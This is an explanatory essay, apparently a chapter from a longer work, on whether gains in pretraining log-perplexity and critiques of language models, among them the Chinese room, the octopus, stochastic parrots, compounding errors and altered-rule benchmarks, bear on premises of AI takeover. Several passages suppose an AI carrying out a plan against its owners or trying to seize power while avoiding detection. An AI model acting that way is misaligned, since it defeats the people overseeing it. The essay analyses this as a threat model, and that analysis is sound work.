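Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess how far the leading companies had improved pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* then reported the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining and before any further training. OpenAI tested the models on internal code that it had kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes AI development as mostly training a very large predictor. He says fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning then bring out the predictor's hidden abilities.

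Log-perplexity is easier to grasp when converted to a number of equally likely choices. A model that always had to guess between *k* equally likely tokens would have a log-perplexity of ln *k*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms, so raising *e* to the log-perplexity gives the number of choices. This is about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 (*e*^0.99) and about 2.5 for GPT-4 (*e*^0.91).

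| Model | Log-perplexity | Effective choices per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

These small differences add up over a long text. The gap between 0.91 and 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens, so the better model gives a typical 100-token passage of real code a probability about three million (*e*^15) times as high. Code often depends on a definition many lines earlier or on what the programmer is trying to do, and a model that picks up more of these connections predicts it better.

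METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, reports in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the later rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier one. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

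The same article reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Outsiders can't check this from the chart. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against the amount of computing used in training instead of dates. If the points formed one smooth curve, OpenAI might just have started to spend faster. A break in the curve would suggest better methods or data.

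According to the blogger thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also published figures for only 13 models, and Cotra and colleagues left the company's internal model out of their fit.

A change of tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the graph. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's total penalty on a file is 90, and the old tokeniser cuts the file into 100 tokens while the new one cuts it into 95. The average penalty per token rises from 0.90 to 0.95, although the model predicts the file equally well. The switch could therefore have hidden some progress after GPT-4, making the earlier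 trend look too flat. It can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

In a partial check, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data with the same tokeniser and placed it close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare models from companies that use different tokenisers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the penalty by the number of bytes of text instead of tokens.

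OpenAI's choice of code as test data is a more serious limitation. A developer can improve the score by adding code to the training data without making the model better at law or history. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures prediction separately in 546 domains of English and code, because one overall figure can hide differences between them. The acceleration is therefore good evidence of faster progress on code like OpenAI's, but weaker evidence of progress in general.

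No one knows the floor for this dataset either. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but about a quarter if it were 0.30.

### Ability without lower loss

Pretraining can't explain all the progress since GPT-4. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Alternatively, OpenAI may have used some of its better pretraining methods to make models cheaper at the same log-perplexity, in which case the graph understates its progress.

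Log-perplexity doesn't measure how much more capable reasoning models have become. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* includes this among the drawbacks Pachocki acknowledges, since a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its measured perplexity. In the test, the model predicts the next token of existing code and can't work through a problem first.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of ability and found that three began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there didn't speed up because reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions.

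In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that people are wrong to credit the change to coding agents. If he is right, both accelerations came from the same technique, and neither shows that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

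### Whether old techniques mean limited ability

A technique's age doesn't limit how well it can work. In 1950, Shannon described how a computer could play chess by looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, largely combined this technique with more computing, examining about 200 million positions a second.

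Deep Blue could only play chess, however fast it ran, because its programmers had given it no way to represent anything else. A language model doesn't have this restriction, because text can describe almost any subject. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger when it identifies something that a particular design can't represent or learn. The perceptron had such a limit, but researchers overcame it by adding layers and using backpropagation, without giving up artificial neurons.

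Some limits of today's methods persist at larger scale. Large models, like small ones, don't learn permanently from their work after release, which bears directly on the fourth takeover premise. Reinforcement learning remains hard to apply to tasks like political strategy, where results can take years to appear. Developers can also run out of money, data or electricity before they reach the next large reduction in error.

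Larger models have also gained abilities that smaller ones of almost the same design lacked. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, while GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. According to OpenAI, abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. This is evidence against inferring a ceiling from the technique alone. It also makes it hard to predict whether the next reduction will bring a particular ability that a takeover would require.

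Lower log-perplexity may not have caused these gains. thezvi objects that almost everything about AI models improves over time, so the score and mathematical skill would be correlated even if the link between them were weak. Google DeepMind researchers also caution that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can assign a high probability to a common mistake because people write it so often.

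## Arguments in principle about what a text predictor can be

Some critics think that better text prediction could never give a machine understanding or reliable reasoning. Their arguments start from what a text predictor is, so they would apply to future models too. Researchers disagree about these arguments. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

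An argument bears on the takeover premises only if it limits what a machine can do, and several of the best-known ones don't.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. To people outside, his answers look as good as a native speaker's. He argued as follows:

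1. Running a program consists only of manipulating symbols according to their shapes.
2. A person could carry out any such program without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles and not by what they are made of.

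The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle's opponents can say that the memorised program would be a second system in the same head, which understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle objected that this second system would know only that one squiggle follows another, but the two sides disagree about whether that is all it would know.

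The scale of a real model also makes intuition a poor guide to what the process as a whole would understand. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a person doing one operation a second would take over 6,000 years to produce a single token.

Even if Searle is right, his argument puts no limit on how a machine can behave, because he assumes that the room's answers are perfect. He also imagined the room inside a robot, with symbols arriving from a camera and his output moving the limbs. Such a robot could carry out a plan against its owners while the man inside followed his rules without knowing that he was controlling a robot.

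Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, apply Searle's reasoning to language models. They argue that writing preserves only relationships between symbols, and that meaning returns when a human reader interprets them. They add that machines will never have a will, because nobody can model one mathematically, and that a computer can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. If a machine needed a will to pursue aims of its own, this would count against the premise that it might do so. But planning in Carlsmith's sense doesn't require a will, and a partial emulation might be good enough for it, just as a forecast can be good enough for planning a voyage.

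### The look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described a machine that converses intelligently by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

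The table came up again in 2026, after Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues claimed in *Nature* that current systems have general intelligence. They argued that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour and should judge machines the same way. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence too. He thinks language models show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe.

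Block assumed, for illustration, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, so his table would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. That size didn't matter to him because he needed the machine to be only logically possible, but it matters for language models, which have limited storage. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is less than one bit for each of Block's sentences, let alone each conversation. A language model must therefore calculate most of its replies from something more general than a list.

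That doesn't prove it is intelligent. Block mentioned a hybrid machine that would combine a few stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. But he also said that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. Maudlin's claim depends on language models being like the table, which the thought experiment can't establish.

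### The octopus

Bender and Koller's argument has more bearing on takeover because it predicts that a text predictor will fail at certain tasks. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) that link an expression *e* to an intention *i* that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to connect the words with a window and with the speaker's wish. The argument is:

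1. Meaning connects language with something outside language.
2. Text contains the language but not the things or intentions it is connected with.
3. A system trained only on text therefore can't learn meaning, and a sufficiently sensitive test will expose it.

They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can still pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

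Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which suggested punching the bear and running to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" and got answers such as seven, six and ten. They argued that no pure language model could solve the addition problem.

That prediction failed. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) cites later work in which small transformers learned addition. It argues that Bender and Koller overlooked a learner's preference for simple explanations. Kepler couldn't touch the planets either, but he worked out their orbits largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already collected. An octopus that preferred simple theories might notice that the use of some words varies with the tides, which it can feel, and use those words to infer the meanings of others. Even without shared experiences, it might recognise talk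 of physics or mathematics from constants such as π.

Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems that learn from form alone. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from code with tests that specify inputs and outputs, if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests. Developers now train models on images and reward them when their code passes tests, so the argument doesn't cover the most capable current systems.

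Some critics reject the definition of meaning that these arguments rely on. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) points out that the claim that models understand nothing assumes meaning depends on reference to things, whereas some researchers think abstract thought depends on how concepts relate to each other. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) similarly objects to judging models by the requirements of a particular linguistic theory.

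### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) was mainly about the environmental impact and financial cost of large models and the poor documentation of their training data, but its title became far better known than its recommendations. A stochastic parrot is a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, based on how likely they are to occur together, without regard to meaning.

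*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the idea, which holds that word co-occurrence, surface grammar and similar patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. If this were true, models should fail at tasks that require abstractions beyond those surface patterns, which would cast doubt on the premise that a machine can handle unfamiliar tasks. Some older results fit the strong version. Mitchell and Krakauer report that the language model BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments, then fell to roughly chance when researchers removed giveaway patterns in words such as "not".

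*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives a counterexample. After one example defined the newly invented phrase "winking at pringles" as indulging in frivolity, models could interpret and reason about new uses of it. Because the phrase was new, no training text could have supplied statistics about it. The paper attributes this ability to extrapolation from patterns in the training data, guided by the context, and denies that it amounts to general intelligence.

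Chains of thought further weaken the comparison with parrots. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own output, though it also argues that these models reason differently from people. Controlled experiments can test the strong version of the parrot hypothesis. A weaker version, that models merely lack an inner grasp of meaning, has the same limited relevance as the Chinese room argument.

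### What good prediction requires

The opposing argument is that good enough prediction requires a model to represent whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer at the end. To predict the name reliably in new novels, a model has to infer it from the clues.

A model that correctly predicts the sums of ten-digit numbers in new text must have learned some procedure that works like addition. It can't have memorised all the sums, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, millions of times more than the number of tokens in any training set.

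A predictor may need abilities that the writer didn't use. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky considers a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model has to factor 8,633 to predict the primes that follow it. The quality of human writing therefore doesn't limit what a model can learn by predicting it.

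But the example also exposes a gap in the argument. For primes with hundreds of digits, perfect prediction would require a fast factoring method that nobody knows, and training won't necessarily find one. Training rewards whatever lowers the average penalty, including crude shortcuts, so a model may learn a general procedure for addition but only scattered associations about how ropes behave. The argument shows that text prediction can lead to real models of the world, but not which ones a particular system has learned.

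The phrase "just next-token prediction" also leaves open how a model works. It describes the target that developers use in pretraining, which many different mechanisms could meet. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but "just reproduction" would be a poor description of how an eye works or why people play chess. Next-token prediction is also only part of the training, because reinforcement learning adds other targets after pretraining.

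### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued since about 2023 that language models can't be reliable over long outputs. Suppose each step has a probability *e* of a mistake, mistakes are independent, and any one of them ruins the result. The probability that all *n* steps succeed is then

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. If the assumptions held, an agent would need an extremely low error rate to carry out the long plans that takeover arguments rely on.

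The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions often fail. Many steps have several acceptable versions, and mistakes tend to cluster in hard problems. A model that made no mistakes on 99 problems out of 100 and failed at every step of the last one would have an average error rate of 1%, yet it would complete 99% of the problems.

Agents can also correct mistakes. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors, and the agent repeats any step that fails the check. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, so the agent completes 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. With a second, independent check of the same quality, it would complete 1,000 steps at the same success rate. The number of checks per step therefore has to grow only slowly as tasks get longer.

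Checking and correcting errors works well in programming, where an agent can run tests and undo a bad change. It works less well when the checker tends to miss the same errors as the model it is checking, or when a step is irreversible. An agent that tried to seize power would face both problems, since it couldn't rehearse the whole attempt and a single mistake might alert its opponents. LeCun's formula therefore applies better to a secret plan that allows only one attempt than to the long software tasks that testers usually use to measure agents.

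### The limits of a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of consecutive steps before it produces a token. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that if the precision of the numbers inside a transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of components can solve.

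Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups many times. Tracking all five cups through a list of swaps of any length is outside TC⁰, if a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true. In that case, a transformer that has to answer in a single pass will fail on long enough lists, however it was trained. If models always had to answer in a single pass, this would be a serious obstacle to planning, where each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

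A chain of thought removes the obstacle because the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, read it back and apply the next swap, so every step is easy. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain depends on the length of the chain. If the number of intermediate steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the chain helps little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer with a small change to its design can solve the cup problem and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it grows as a polynomial of the input's length, such as the square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

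These theorems are about which calculations a model could perform with some setting of its parameters. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, or that a company will pay for a chain of thought long enough to complete the calculation.

### Whether learning intelligence is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can create humanlike intelligence by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can sample as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast, reliable method for this task would also solve an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that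 no fast method exists for such problems, because the time required seems to grow extremely quickly as the problems get larger.

The theorem would rule out even a rough imitation of people across many situations, because the engineer only has to beat chance by a small margin. It would therefore undermine the premise that any system made by machine learning has broad ability.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Guerzhoy objects that the proof assumes, without justification, that pairs of situations and behaviours can follow any distribution, including ones constructed to be hard to learn. Human behaviour has a particular structure, and a problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-hard, for example, but people routinely solve the ones in newspapers.

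Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Its defenders would have to define "humanlike" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for the inductive biases of real learning systems, meaning their built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Until someone does both, the theorem shows only that no method can learn everything, and it remains open whether a method can learn human behaviour.

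### Why models state falsehoods confidently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues explain mathematically why models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. They show that producing only valid answers is at least as hard as telling valid answers from invalid ones. Apart from some correction terms, a pretrained model's rate of false answers is at least twice its error rate when used to classify answers as valid or invalid.

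Some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of such facts missing from the training data by using the share that appear in it exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

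Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 50% confidence would then average 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 by answering, so it does better to abstain. With 90% confidence, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer.

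The theory of hallucination doesn't support the claim that language models can never be reliable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid all false answers by answering only a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. That system would be much less useful, so developers have to balance errors against refusals. Overconfidence handicaps a machine that has to plan in unfamiliar conditions, where it can't look up the answer. But if the overconfidence comes largely from the scoring rules, developers have a commercial reason to correct it. A model that could judge when it was likely to be wrong would also plan better.

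## Controlled experiments on understanding

Researchers have tested models on altered versions of familiar tasks, because arguments in principle can't settle how a particular model will handle an unfamiliar problem. A small change to the rules should make little difference if a model has learned a general method, but should lower its accuracy if it mostly recalls the usual version. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told a conference in 2024 that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation", according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*. By that definition, these experiments bear directly on the first takeover premise, which requires a machine to cope with tasks its developers didn't prepare it for.

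### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 48 = 83. In base 9, each column counts in nines instead of tens, so 5 + 8 gives 4 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 84. People can adapt to the change if they understand carrying, but not if they have only memorised sums.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 did best, with these results:

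| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Told to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

When given no examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. This suggests memory played a part. When given a number in base 9, GPT-4 named the next one correctly 90% of the time, so it had mostly understood the instructions.

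Most of the 11 tasks that Wu and colleagues tried gave similar results. They invented a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at working out what short programs would do fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in the new language. In logic problems, replacing the premises with ones that contradict common sense lowered its accuracy from 98.8% to 82.7%. Models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, and those that did better on the normal version tended to do better on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in the same model.

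An altered task may also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that a musician might handle a melody in an unusual key by first recalling it in the usual one. They expected people to manage the altered tasks given enough time, but didn't test anyone. The worked examples are the best evidence that GPT-4 had some general method. Sixteen sums can't contain the answers to a thousand others, so the examples must have helped it apply a procedure it largely had already.

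Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis compared models with people on puzzles such as "If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" Nearly everyone answers ijkm, and so did the models. Lewis and Mitchell then invented alphabets, including one in which b and u had swapped places. Science News reports that people still did well, but every GPT model in the study did worse. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the altered puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly at the time. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did, so its weakness at counting had hidden some ability to see the analogy.

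### Likely and unlikely answers

Training on text could also make a model favour answers that sound probable. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

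A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose the coded letters favour an unusual word over a common one by 9 to 1, but the common word is 20 times as frequent in that context. The combined odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the common word, so a model that weighs both kinds of evidence writes that one. Weighing both is sensible when reading smudged text, and people also overlook misprints because they see the word they expect. But it is a mistake when decoding a cipher, because the letters determine the answer exactly.

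In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning had made it much better at these tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers, which suggests that they were harder for it.

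The original experiments had found a second weakness, a large gap between performance on common tasks and on rare variants of them. This gap almost disappeared in o1-preview. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The gap returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. o1-preview was better at sorting a list alphabetically than in reverse when all the words began with "i". A perfect score on an easy task therefore doesn't rule out a weakness on a harder one.

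### School mathematics with changed details

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems that developers often used to advertise their models. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because the originals had leaked into their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, the drop was negligible.

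They also made the questions longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so 60 minutes cost $31. The next version lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the total $24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, for a total of $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and it fell faster as conditions accumulated.

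The most widely reported test added an irrelevant fact. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such additions lowered accuracy by more than 65 percentage points in the worst case, and by 17.5 points even for o1-preview. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant fact, usually didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically.

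Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Across the 50 sets of 100 questions, one model's accuracy varied by 12 points and another's by 15, which they found striking. But chance alone could explain the spread. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 × 100) = 4 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues could still object that a pupil who has mastered a problem has a better than 80% chance of solving it with new numbers.

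That pupil is hypothetical, however, because the researchers didn't give the questions to any children. Textbook problems rarely include useless facts, so a child might also assume that the small kiwis matter. The test does show that a model can follow a habit from its training when the words of the question don't support it. By 2026 OpenAI had a model that solved open problems in mathematics, which would be hard to do without ignoring irrelevant facts. The best models therefore probably no longer fail in this simple way, although research mathematics doesn't test for it directly.

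### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *N* disks, stacked on one peg in order of size. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can move only when the other *N* − 1 disks are on the spare peg, and those disks must then move again to end up on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore

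*T*(*N*) = 2 × *T*(*N* − 1) + 1, with *T*(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or *T*(*N*) = 2^*N* − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the rule for finding the next move stays the same.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, used this puzzle and three others to compare reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought. It tested two such pairs, the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model in the pairs made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

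Surprisingly, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the complete method and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop a general ability to reason.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. He ran the tests for this reply and credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. His decisive objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted such cases as failures.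 They removed these cases in a revised version of their paper, noting that most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen's other main objection was that a full list of moves can exceed the limit on a model's output. The third column of this table uses his estimate of 10 tokens per move. The last column shows the chance of a perfect solution if each move independently has a 0.27% chance of being wrong, a rate chosen to make the chance of success at eight disks about 50%.

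| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.01% |

The limit of 64,000 tokens makes 13 disks impossible, but it can't explain failure at eight. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models had usually gone wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, a 2025 retest, also counts against Lawsen's explanation, because no model cut its answer short when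 asked for a complete solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. Gemini still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled with only four disks, often making legal moves back and forth indefinitely. But in River Crossing, Gemini solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Part of Apple's result therefore came from impossible puzzles, but the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was real.

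Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out such tools, much as a teacher might ask students to solve an integral by hand. But the takeover premises concern systems that can use tools. An agent that runs a memorised program still solves the puzzle, and its limits appear only when it needs a program that no one has written.

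A simple explanation for the collapse is that small mistakes add up, as in LeCun's argument about long outputs. The last column of the table shows how a constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability, because the number of moves grows so fast. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks had randomly assigned labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, and the pattern fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning.

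Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule this out by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, but the collapse still occurred. That removes one source of random error, though a network can also make mistakes when it calculates the probabilities. The researchers also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. This is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate, because each move follows the same rule.

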